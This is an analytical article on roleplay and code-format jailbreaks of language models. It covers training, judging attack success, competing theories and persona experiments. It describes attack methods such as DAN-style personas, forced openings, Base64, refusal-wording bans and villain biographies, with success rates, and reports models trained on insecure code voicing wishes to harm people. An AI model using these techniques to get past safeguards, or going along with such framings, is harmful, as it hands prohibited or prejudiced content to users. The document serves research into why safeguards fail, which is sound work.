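# Roleplay and code-format jailbreaks of language models, and what they show about learned biases

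## Safety training, roleplay prompts and code-format prompts

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chatbots also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime or for statements that demean people because of their race, religion or sex. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what this training taught it to refuse. Two of the many kinds of jailbreak work by presenting the request differently. A roleplay prompt assigns the model a character and asks for the answer in that character's voice, while a code-format prompt asks for the answer as a program or as the completion of an unfinished one.

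Roleplay and code-format prompts have both elicited prejudiced statements about groups of people from models that decline to make such statements when asked directly. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, for instance, a user got it to write a short program that judged who would make a good scientist based on race and gender. Such cases raise the questions of why a change of speaker or format gets a request past a refusal, and whether the prejudice was already in the model or the model produced it to suit the prompt.

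### From predicted text to an assistant

Training begins with a very large collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, mentions books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it raises the sum of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

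A base model continues text, and a continuation is often a poor answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

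A base model already has the abilities that personas and code draw on. To continue a story well, it has to keep track of what each character knows and wants, and to continue a forum quarrel, it has to imitate the participants, including the unpleasant ones. Marks and colleagues compare the base model to an author who can write many characters, and they call each character a persona. The helpful assistant is one of these personas. Before developers had better methods, they could get a rough assistant from a base model by formatting the prompt as a dialogue and putting some sample conversations before it. Code works similarly. When a document opens with the first line of a function, the most likely continuation is the rest of the function.

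Developers now retrain the base model so that the assistant's manner no longer depends on such staging. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to build the InstructGPT models from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to predict those responses as it would any other text. This step, called fine-tuning on examples, used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative responses from the model to some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much a person would like the response. Finally, the language model generated responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement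 learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The last two steps, starting with the ranking, are called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Safety training uses examples and rewards to teach a model to refuse or avoid some outputs. Fine-tuning on examples pushes the model, token by token, towards one particular response. Reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, works on the whole response and includes negative feedback, so a developer can penalize harmful answers as well as reward good ones. Current developers use it as one of several training stages. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

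### What a refusal is

A refusal is a sentence or two of generated text in which the model declines a request, sometimes with a reason or an alternative. Safety training makes that text the likely continuation of certain requests. The problems arise from how the model learns to recognize those requests.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent a prompt appeared to show. The decision therefore depended heavily on the request's wording. In one example, two prompts asked for exactly the same technical information, one in neutral terms and the other in slightly more suspicious terms. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness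 and one for the safety of the response itself. An unsafe answer now gets no reward, however innocent the request looked, while a polite refusal with a useful alternative can still score well.

In a controlled comparison between two otherwise matched models, Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made answers safer where the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same where the intent was openly malicious. Their test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic on sensitive topics, so the result is no direct measure of resistance to personas or code. It does support the diagnosis that training on the request alone leaves a gap for rewording. Other developers of safety methods have moved the same way: *ALTSTEER*, a 2026 paper on controlling refusals, describes *ALTSTEER* (2026)

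 as a method that keeps the refusal and steers its wording towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

Developers set out in written policies what their models should refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids content that demeans or dehumanises people on grounds such as race, religion, gender or disability, but allows such content to be quoted for analysis or teaching. A user may ask for a speech mocking his own baldness, but user instructions do not lift the rule on protected groups. The Model Spec also treats disguised content (written backwards, in cipher, in another language) as equivalent to the same content in plain form. Writing content in a character's voice or as code should therefore make no difference to whether it is allowed. Jailbreaks exploit the gap between such policies and the behaviour that training produces.

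### One question in three forms

A user asks a chatbot whether people from Arden or Brill, two invented towns, are more honest. The model declines to generalise, saying that honesty varies from person to person and that the name of a town is no guide to it. Roleplay and code-format prompts alter this kind of response.

Now the user describes an innkeeper with strong opinions about everyone who passes through, and asks him the same question. The innkeeper is a persona, a character or role that a prompt tells the model to adopt. If the model adopts the persona, it answers as the innkeeper and names a town.

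In the code version, the user writes the start of a function that takes a town's name and returns an honesty score, then asks the model to finish it. The completed function might return 0.8 for Arden and 0.6 for Brill. These scores rank Arden above Brill for honesty, even though the function contains no sentence about anyone's character.

| Form of the question | Speaker | Format of the answer | Content asked for |
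|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The assistant | Prose | A comparison of the two towns' honesty |
| Roleplay prompt | An innkeeper | Prose | The same comparison |
| Code-format prompt | The assistant, as programmer | A function with scores | The same comparison |

A model could still decline in either altered form. The innkeeper might say that he has met rogues from both towns, and the function might return the same score for each, or an error message. Researchers have offered two main explanations for why models often comply instead. One is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not extend to a format that the model can otherwise handle. The concern about code is that developers conduct safety training mostly in natural language, as *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues,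 2024) points out.

### Judges and success rates

To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers need a judge to count its successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. A jailbreak turns an original request P into a new prompt P′, and the model returns a response R. The judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, assesses R against the original P and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the running example, P is the direct question about the towns, P′ is the question to the innkeeper, and a sensible judge returns 1 if the reply ranks the towns.

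The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the jailbreak draws an answer that the judge counts as prohibited. Where an attacker may try several times, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

ASR = (1/n) Σ_i 1[at least one response to request i has J = 1],

where n is the number of requests, J is the judge's verdict and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The number of attempts makes a large difference. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K; with p at 1%, 90 attempts give a chance of about 60%. Repetition can even do without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B in their original wording. Single attempts yielded no success by the strictest of the standards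 they applied to that model's answers. With 100 attempts at each request, the same judge counted a success for half of the requests. A refusal on one occasion is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse on the next.

The choice of judge can affect a jailbreak's measured success rate more than the choice of attack. The same team tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models, with 150 combinations of request and model for each kind. One kind translates the request into a language with little training data. It scored 96.0% with a keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. The team read the 50 final responses selected for one of the models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. A jailbreak built on a science-fiction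 story, closer to roleplay, scored 66% with the keyword judge, 37.3% with the language model and zero with a classifier trained on human preferences. The team had no independent labels for each response, so it could not say which judge was right about the science-fiction jailbreak.

Model judges also err in the other direction, by missing harmful responses. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) checked their judge, GPT-4, against 300 hand-labelled responses and found that it missed about a third of the harmful ones. Code is also difficult to judge because the objectionable content may be in a list or a number. Ren and colleagues extracted the content from the program before passing it to their judge. A keyword judge would count the Arden and Brill function as a successful jailbreak even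 if it returned equal scores, because the function contains no apology.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that, in general, a judge only approximates the criterion researchers care about. The value of a success rate depends on whether it measures what researchers think it does. This is a serious problem when studying prejudice, because even a correct judgment that an output is biased doesn't by itself show that the model has a learned bias.

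### Learned associations and elicited bias

Suppose the innkeeper replies that Brill people would cheat their own mothers. This could have happened in two ways. The training documents may have been full of stories about swindlers from Brill, so the model learned a link between the town and dishonesty that safety training kept out of its direct answers. Or the model may have had no leaning about either town. The prompt called for an opinionated innkeeper, and innkeepers of that sort in fiction tend to look down on somebody, so the model may have picked Brill only because it had to name some town.

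A learned association is a link between a group and a trait that the model acquired in training, whether or not it ever states it. An elicited bias is a biased output that someone obtains with a particular prompt. The innkeeper's line is certainly an elicited bias, but its wording does not show whether a learned association lies behind it. The function is just as hard to interpret. Its opening lines call for a score for each town, and there would be little reason to write a function that gave every town the same score, so unequal scores may reflect the task more than the towns. For invented towns, it is natural to assume that the model had no prior leaning, apart from whatever the sound of a name suggests. For real groups, the training documents contain many stereotypes, so unequal scores could reflect either a learned association or the task.

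A refusal is just as uninformative about what the model has learned, because a model with a strong association and a model with none may decline the direct question in the same words. Some evidence suggests that training can improve what a model says without removing such associations. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did not do significantly better on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias. That result concerns models from 2022, and stereotype tests also measure a model's outputs, which still have to be interpreted.

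Measurements inside models support the same conclusion, though less directly. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which tools that identify concepts in a base model's internal activity still worked after the model's later training, which suggests that many of its concepts survive. They are unsure how complete their account is, and the survival of a concept of a group doesn't show that a prejudice about that group survives. Lambert also warns against treating later training as superficial. He thinks the view that it mainly draws out what the base model already contains fits light retraining better than the heavy reinforcement learning now common in leading models.

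Comparing outputs can help a researcher tell whether a bias was learned or came from the prompt. The researcher can swap the two names in the prompt and run it many times, replace the innkeeper with other characters, or put a version of the question to the base model. If the model describes Brill as less honest throughout, a learned association becomes the better explanation. If it calls whichever town is named second less honest, the bias comes from the prompt. If the prompt already states that the innkeeper hates Brill, the innkeeper's answer is almost no evidence of what the model learned.

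## Theories of why a persona or a code format defeats refusal

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two explanations already mentioned, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). They are prominent but still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from them but says that researchers still don't understand well why particular attacks succeed.

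Refusal competes with other objectives, including following instructions and predicting text. A prompt can be written so that refusing would break an instruction or produce very unlikely text. Wei and colleagues showed this with a prompt that asked the model to open its answer with a particular cheerful phrase. The model tends to obey because the request for a phrase is harmless, and in ordinary writing a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening. They tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. It gave on-topic answers to seven (22%), compared with two (6%) when the required opening was just "Hello!" and one (3%) when the requests were unaltered. With so few requests, the direction of the result is more certain than its size. In a second test, GPT-4 answered a quarter of the requests when the prompt forbade the usual wording of refusals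 and none when those rules were reversed.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what developers optimise. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT maximises, roughly,

reward − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text).

The KL term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary documents well. Both pull the model towards its old predictions, while the reward pulls it towards refusing. A larger model trained in the same way has the same conflict, so Wei and colleagues don't expect scale alone to resolve it. But the formula doesn't show how strong the pull is for any given prompt, and developers can change the reward, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

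The other hypothesis, mismatched generalisation, is that a base model learns from a far larger and more varied set of documents than safety training uses, so it acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in this form, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones when told to reply in Base64 too. It was less safe here than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 3% and gave unclear responses to 91% because it mostly couldn't decode the text.

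Roleplay fits competing objectives best. A user who asks a model playing an innkeeper which town is more honest has also told it to stay in character, and a remark about not judging people by their town would break character. Wei and colleagues interpret the well-known DAN prompt, which tells ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules, in the same way, because it gives many instructions about the part and requires the answer to begin with the character's name. Code fits mismatched generalisation best. A model may have learned to decline a question about the honesty of two towns without learning to decline a request for a function that scores the towns' honesty. Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats, such as the data format JSON, among the abilities that safety training may miss.

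The division is not strict. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model apparently trained against harmful roleplay, refused every harmful request in all the roleplay attacks tested, including one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. If more roleplay training makes these attacks fail, then they worked partly because earlier training covered roleplay poorly. Claude also refused a harmless control request presented with these personas, which suggests that it had learned to reject the roleplay itself rather than judge the request. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack still worked on Claude.

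A code prompt that demands a finished function and nothing else leaves no natural place for an apology, which makes it harder for the model to refuse, just as a persona does. The instructions around the code also matter. In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) took out the wording in their code attack that discouraged refusals, and the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 32%.

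Results that support one hypothesis over the other are therefore hard to find. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes testing mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, because a combination should lie further from anything in safety training. But combining attacks also adds instructions, so the competing objectives hypothesis predicts the same outcome. Wei and colleagues drew on both hypotheses when they combined a required opening, a ban on refusal wording and Base64. The combination worked on 56% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 22%, 25% and 34% for the individual parts.

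A sharper test would give the model identical instructions in prose and in code. If code still defeated refusal more often, and safety training on code then removed the difference, mismatched generalisation would be the better explanation. If the difference survived that training, or disappeared once the instructions matched, that would be evidence against mismatched generalisation as the explanation for code. Competing objectives would be a weaker explanation if a persona worked equally well without any pressure to stay in character. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

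### The model as a player of characters

Another account starts from the base model's ability to write many kinds of speaker. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as something like an improvising actor who doesn't choose a part in advance. At each point in a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range.

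They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. No single object was fixed before the chatbot named one, and on this view no single character is fixed during a conversation either.

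In symbols, the account treats the model's behaviour as a mixture:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) · P(answer | prompt, c).

Here c is a character, P(c | prompt) is the weight the prompt gives that character, and the last factor is the chance that the character would give the answer. A roleplay prompt works mainly by changing P(c | prompt).

One paragraph of description can give most of the weight to a character that had almost none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are only two characters, an assistant who declines to compare Arden and Brill and a compliant speaker who compares them. After the direct question, the compliant speaker has a weight of 0.02, which is odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The user then adds the description of the innkeeper, which is 200 times as likely to come before a compliant speaker's lines as before a refusing assistant's. By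 Bayes' rule, the odds rise by that factor to about 4.08, and the weight becomes 4.08/5.08, or about 0.80. If the compliant speaker ranks the towns 90% of the time and the assistant 1% of the time, the chance of a ranking rises from about 3% to about 72%.

The model's associations with the two towns have not changed in this example. They affect the last factor of the equation, the probability of a particular answer given the character, as does everything the model has learned about how opinionated innkeepers talk. Shanahan and colleagues therefore warn against treating a jailbroken chatbot's abuse as the base model's true voice, which they think does not exist.

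Their paper deals with base models and mostly leaves safety training aside. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to trained assistants. They treat the base model as a distribution over hypotheses about what the assistant is like, and later training as evidence about which hypothesis is right. Training the model to give response y to input x adds weight to the hypotheses under which the assistant would give that response and takes weight from the others. Several hypotheses still have some weight after training, so a prompt can shift the balance again.

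This would explain why jailbreaks can work by putting many invented exchanges before the real request, each showing the assistant complying with something harmful. Each exchange is evidence that this assistant complies. If each exchange tripled the odds that it does, five would multiply them by 243, enough to produce the takeover in the example above. If this account is right, such attacks should grow stronger with length, and a persona should be able to work without any order to obey.

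Marks and colleagues' best evidence for this view comes from training rather than prompts. Models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, this effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain that unrequested sabotage is evidence of a malicious character, while requested sabotage is evidence only of an obedient one. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

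The account has most difficulty explaining attacks that suggest no character. A computer search can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply, and Marks and colleagues doubt that the model takes such a string as a sign of a more compliant assistant. They propose that the string corrupts the model's portrayal of the assistant, somewhat as drink might affect a novelist's portrayal of a character. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute, because its defenders could attribute any result that doesn't fit to a corrupted portrayal. Marks and colleagues do say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or character in the training documents would count against the account.

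Code-format prompts pose a milder version of the same problem, because the speaker in the Arden and Brill function is still the assistant. Calling it a programmer who finishes whatever code is on the page would stretch "character" to mean little more than "way of responding", and the account would then explain less than mismatched generalisation does.

The persona account may also become less accurate as training changes. Models learn to play characters from their original training on documents, and Anthropic's *persona selection model* page asks whether they will become less like personas as later training grows longer and more intensive.

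### The Waluigi effect and a limit theorem

A bolder claim about characters is the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) conjectures that training a model to have a property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property. Nardo gives three related reasons. In books and on forums, rules tend to appear where people break them. Once a well-behaved character has been described, specifying its opposite takes little extra information, because only the traits need reversing. Stories with a hero also usually have an antagonist.

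Nardo also argues that a long conversation will tend to end with the model playing the bad character. Polite lines could always come from a villain pretending to be polite, but a single openly hostile line rules out the sincere character. The main evidence is a set of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and stayed rude.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the asymmetry, though the asymmetry is real. Suppose the sincere character is always polite, the impostor is polite half of the time, and the two start with equal weight. Each polite line halves the impostor's odds, so after five his weight is about 3%. The chance that he ever reveals himself can't exceed 50%, his starting weight, however long the conversation lasts. A model that can see only the latest part of a conversation would lose some of this evidence, which makes a collapse more likely but doesn't make the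 general argument sound.

The central conjecture also implies that a safety-trained model should be easier to push into a given kind of bad behaviour than its base model, which researchers can test. Claude v1.3's refusal of every harmful roleplay request is some evidence against the conjecture, though no one ran the same prompts on its base model in that experiment.

Yotam Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), assume that a model's output distribution is a mixture of a badly behaved part, with some weight above zero, and a remainder, and that the two parts stay statistically distinguishable as the text goes on. They prove that some prompt will then bring the model's average behaviour arbitrarily close to that of the bad part. The prompt may have to be longer if the bad part has less initial weight or is harder to tell from the rest.

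Under the mixture equation, a prompt can make a ranking only as likely as the compliant speaker makes it. Even if that speaker's weight reached 1, the chance of a ranking would be 90%, because that is how often the compliant speaker gives one. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a prompt can make any possible output almost certain, though readers sometimes take it that way. It also doesn't show that the required prompt is short, natural or easy to find. The result would not apply to a defence that kept the required prompt longer than the model could read, or that removed the bad part completely.

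The mixture describes behaviour but is not a known mechanism. Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on whether a network represents characters internally. Many different sets of characters and weights can produce exactly the same output probabilities, so outputs alone can't show which set, if any, the network uses. Researchers have to look inside the network, for instance at the refusal direction that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers.

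### Safety training as a thin layer

Another account concerns how much safety training changes a model. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities as a base model, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. In support, they fine-tuned a large base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning, and got a capable assistant. This is good evidence that a little training can bring out an assistant's manner, but much weaker evidence about refusals, which the experiment was not designed to test, or about models with far more later training.

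In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that much of the protection from safety training lay in how a model began its answer. They compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token on harmful answers, and the largest differences were in the first few tokens. Base models usually kept refusing when the researchers started their answers with a stock refusal phrase, which made them look almost as safe as the trained models. The researchers could also often get a trained model to continue a harmful answer by supplying its opening words.

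Both kinds of prompt change how the answer begins. The innkeeper's reply starts with a greeting or complaint, and the function starts with a line of code. If training has mostly taught the model to open with an apology, either start takes it past the point where that training is strongest. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect with Base64. GPT-4 answered 9% of the time when they encoded only the request, and 34% of the time when they also asked for an encoded answer. They inferred that the start of the output helps determine whether the model refuses.

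The thin-layer account describes where a refusal is weak but doesn't explain why a particular prompt changes the opening words. Either an instruction to stay in character or a shift of weight towards another character could do this, so the account is compatible with both of the others. Its own prediction is that teaching a model to stop partway through a harmful answer should weaken many different attacks at once. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and the model became more resistant to several attacks. If a persona still worked on a model that reliably refuses mid-answer, that would be evidence against the account as an explanation of roleplay.

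Other evidence suggests that refusals are easy to undo. *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, by yongzx, cites a finding by Qi and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless material, such as a question about the three primary colours, can leave a model unable to refuse harmful requests. The thin-layer account predicts that most learned prejudiced associations survive safety training. Comparing these associations in a model's activations before and after that training tests the prediction more directly than a successful jailbreak does.

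### The dispute over alignment by default

Some researchers expect capable models to learn human values from their training documents without great difficulty, and more reliably as the models improve. This view is called alignment by default. The 2026 essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats jailbreaks as a test of it.

The essay considers only flagrant cases, such as requests for nerve agent recipes. The rule against helping people cause obvious serious harm is simple, common in the training documents and heavily reinforced in later training, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow it. If models absorb human values easily, they should have absorbed this rule, yet changing the language, tense or file format of a request has repeatedly got round it. The essay concludes that safety training taught models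 narrow cues that go with harmful requests rather than the rule itself. It calls this inner misalignment, which means that a model has learned a different aim from the one its training was meant to instil.

A commenter on the essay draws on the persona account to argue that only agents can have aims, and that the agents here are the characters. On this view, when a roleplay prompt brings in DAN, the helpful assistant is as well-meaning as before, but a different character is answering. The essay's author accepts that personas are closer to agents than the whole model is, but points out that users are exposed to the whole model. Alignment by default would require the good character to be easy to train and also easy to keep in charge under attack. The author regards jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second condition and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agrees about the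 second, so the reply defends much less of alignment by default than it first appears to.

The same commenter argues more convincingly that an assistant can fall for a jailbreak without having bad values, just as a person can be tricked into doing harm. Many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping really would be right, or at least harmless. In one old example, the user claims that a late grandmother used to recite a dangerous recipe as a lullaby, so the user must already know it. An assistant that believes this is gullible, but the story can only work on something that responds to moral reasons.

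This reply is convincing for attacks that depend on a false story, but neither side knew what share of real jailbreaks those are. It doesn't cover gibberish strings or changes of format. A request for a function that scores two towns includes no lie about why the user wants it, so deception can't be the reason if the model refuses the question in prose but answers it in code. The essay's case is weaker at another point, because it assumes without any measurement that a jailbroken model still knows the request is harmful.

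Its argument also applies only partly to prejudice. A rule against helping with nerve agents has no reasonable exception for fiction, but a novelist may have good reason to want a bigoted innkeeper. A model that writes the innkeeper's insult may have failed to apply its rule against prejudice, or may have applied it with an exception for fiction.

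## Experiments with assigned personas

The theories leave open whether a persona's character matters or only the instructions that come with it. Experimenters have put the same requests to a model with and without a persona, and compared one persona with another. Their results depend heavily on whether they counted refusals, harmful answers or convincing acting.

### An early test on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna

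Shah and colleagues ran an early large experiment in 2023. They drew up 43 categories of prohibited content, such as promoting sexism or spreading malware, and used one question for each. They asked GPT-4 each question three times under each of 15 persona prompts, which produced 1,935 answers. For comparison, they also asked each question 20 times without a persona. GPT-4 also judged whether each answer contained harmful content of the intended kind.

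The judge counted 0.23% of GPT-4's answers as harmful without a persona and 42.48% with one. The same prompts also raised the rate from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B, an openly available model. These rates are probably too low, because the judge tended to miss harmful answers. If its errors on the team's hand-labelled sample were typical, GPT-4's true rate with personas was about 59%.

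Shah and colleagues report a 185-fold increase in harmful answers from GPT-4, but the baseline amounts to two harmful answers out of 860, so the ratio means little. The questions were also neutrally worded, so the baseline does not measure how often the model refuses. One question asked it to describe the roles of men and women in society, which it could do harmlessly. The experiment therefore shows that a persona can lead a model to answer an ordinary question with prejudice, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a persona gets a model past a refusal.

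Prejudice was among the easiest kinds of content to obtain. Across the three models, the judge classified an average of 96% of answers as harmful in the xenophobia category, 82% for homophobia and 81% for sexism, but only 10% for malware and 3% for theft. A persona can express prejudice in one sentence, whereas help with malware takes technical detail that a neutral question doesn't call for. Because each category had only one question, the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the wording. For example, the question in the genocide category was about population control methods, which Shah and colleagues admit is not strictly the same subject.

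All these figures describe 2023 versions of the models. Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) later could not reproduce the attack. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, they report that the model consistently flagged the prompts as violations of usage policies. Developers may have trained against prompts of this kind, which Shah and colleagues had disclosed to them. Collu and colleagues still succeeded with different personas, including on models that were in use in 2025.

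### Fewer refusals without more harm

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless answer. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured refusals and harmful answers separately. They used an automated search to find personas that lowered the refusal rate, then tested the best ones on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 1,200 prompts from TrustLLM, both public collections. A classifier counted refusals, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful. The team checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's judgments by hand and agreed with 95.

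The table gives their AdvBench results as percentages. "Persuasion" is an existing attack that rewrites a request so it appears to have a legitimate purpose.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: refusals | GPT-4o-mini: harmful answers | GPT-4o: refusals | GPT-4o: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 98.7 | 4.8 | 99.2 | 3.7 |
| Persona alone | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Persuasion alone | 59.8 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 54.6 |
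| Persona and persuasion | 0.8 | 68.1 | 0.8 | 71.2 |

Used alone, the persona eliminated almost all detected refusals but led to almost no additional harmful output. The models usually avoided the request while staying in the persona's playful, self-mocking character. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model cheerfully suggested a fizzing toy volcano. Many of these answers were in effect refusals, but the classifier missed them because they lacked the usual wording. The search used that classifier to select personas, so it would have favoured those that disguised refusals as well as those that prevented them.

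The combined attack shows that disguise is only part of the explanation. Adding the persona to persuasion raised the rate of harmful answers, as judged separately by their content, by 20 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and about 17 on GPT-4o. In each model, refusals fell by roughly three for every additional harmful answer. The persona therefore seems to make outright refusal less likely, while the persuasive framing seems to give the model a reason to supply the content, and many requests need both to succeed.

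About 95% of answers to AdvBench requests stayed harmless even with the apology removed. This is difficult to reconcile with a strong version of the thin-layer account, in which safety training adds little more than an apology at the start, because removing the apology should then have released the harmful answer. A defender of the account could reply that the playful opening was itself a refusal in different words, so the layer was still there.

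The result fits the competing-objectives explanation better. As the search went on, the surviving personas contained more style instructions. In the final round for GPT-4o-mini, 29 of the 35 personas specified short sentences, up from one at the start, and 23 specified self-mocking humour, up from three. A model could follow such instructions with a joke that changes the subject, but not with a stock refusal.

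Zhang and colleagues report in summary that their personas cut refusals by 50 to 70% and raised the success of other attacks by 10 to 20%. The first range roughly matches their results when they tested a persona on a different model from the one on which they had found it. On the TrustLLM prompts, refusals fell by 72 percentage points on GPT-4o, 55 on DeepSeek-V3 and 50 on Qwen2.5-14B, but by only 19 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from adding a persona to another attack also varied, and one combination on GPT-4o did slightly worse than the other attack without the persona.

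Ordinary characters had much less effect than the optimised ones. The search began with 35 characters from novels and films. With the most effective of these, GPT-4o still refused 93.7% of the AdvBench requests, though GPT-4o-mini refused only 47.5%. Giving a model just any character to play therefore does not reliably defeat refusal.

### No rules, a name or a biography

Collu and colleagues gave the model a character with a detailed life story, which makes prohibited answers natural for that character without mentioning rules. The DAN prompt instead tells the model that it is free of its rules. In the running example, the user would describe an innkeeper's career and grudges and let his opinion of Brill follow from them, rather than telling the assistant that it may now compare towns. The biography relies less on orders that conflict with refusal and more on evidence about who is speaking,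 so it comes closer to testing the persona account.

The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.5-flash 40 prohibited questions, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. They compared four conditions: no persona, a persona with only a common name, a persona with only a name the model had suggested for a villain, and a persona with a full biography. They recorded whether the model supplied the prohibited information, supplied it with a warning, or did not supply it.

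GPT-3.5-turbo supplied information without a warning for 37 of the 40 questions when given a biography, up to 17 when given a villain's name, and none when given a common name or no persona. Gemini did so for none of the questions without a persona. With a biography, it did so for 38 and answered the other two with warnings.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of going from a name to a biography, because other things changed too. The biography came with a longer conversation in the character's style, and each biography was tested on only the ten questions that suited it, while each bare name was tested on all 40. The experiment shows that a prompt can succeed without telling the model to ignore its rules, but not that a biography works better than telling a model it has no rules, because no condition used a DAN-style prompt.

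The comparison of names is cleaner, though its results are odd. Collu and colleagues suggest that a sinister name gives the model a villain's traits, and that GPT-3.5-turbo revealed little prohibited information under one respectable name because the title "Dr." suggested a trustworthy person. Yet the same name was the most effective one on Gemini, with 19 unqualified answers. Even under two common names, Gemini gave prohibited information for 14 and 13 questions, mostly with a warning. With no persona, it gave none. A name may therefore work partly by moving the conversation away from the assistant character, whatever sort of person the name suggests.

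Collu and colleagues later automated the biography attack and ran it 20 times on each question. It succeeded at least once on 39 of 40 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on all 40 with GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and its scores matched the team's own on 97 of 100 sampled answers. With 20 attempts at each question, even an attack that usually fails would often succeed at least once. The team tried only two questions on two newer models, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek V3, and the attack succeeded on both questions.

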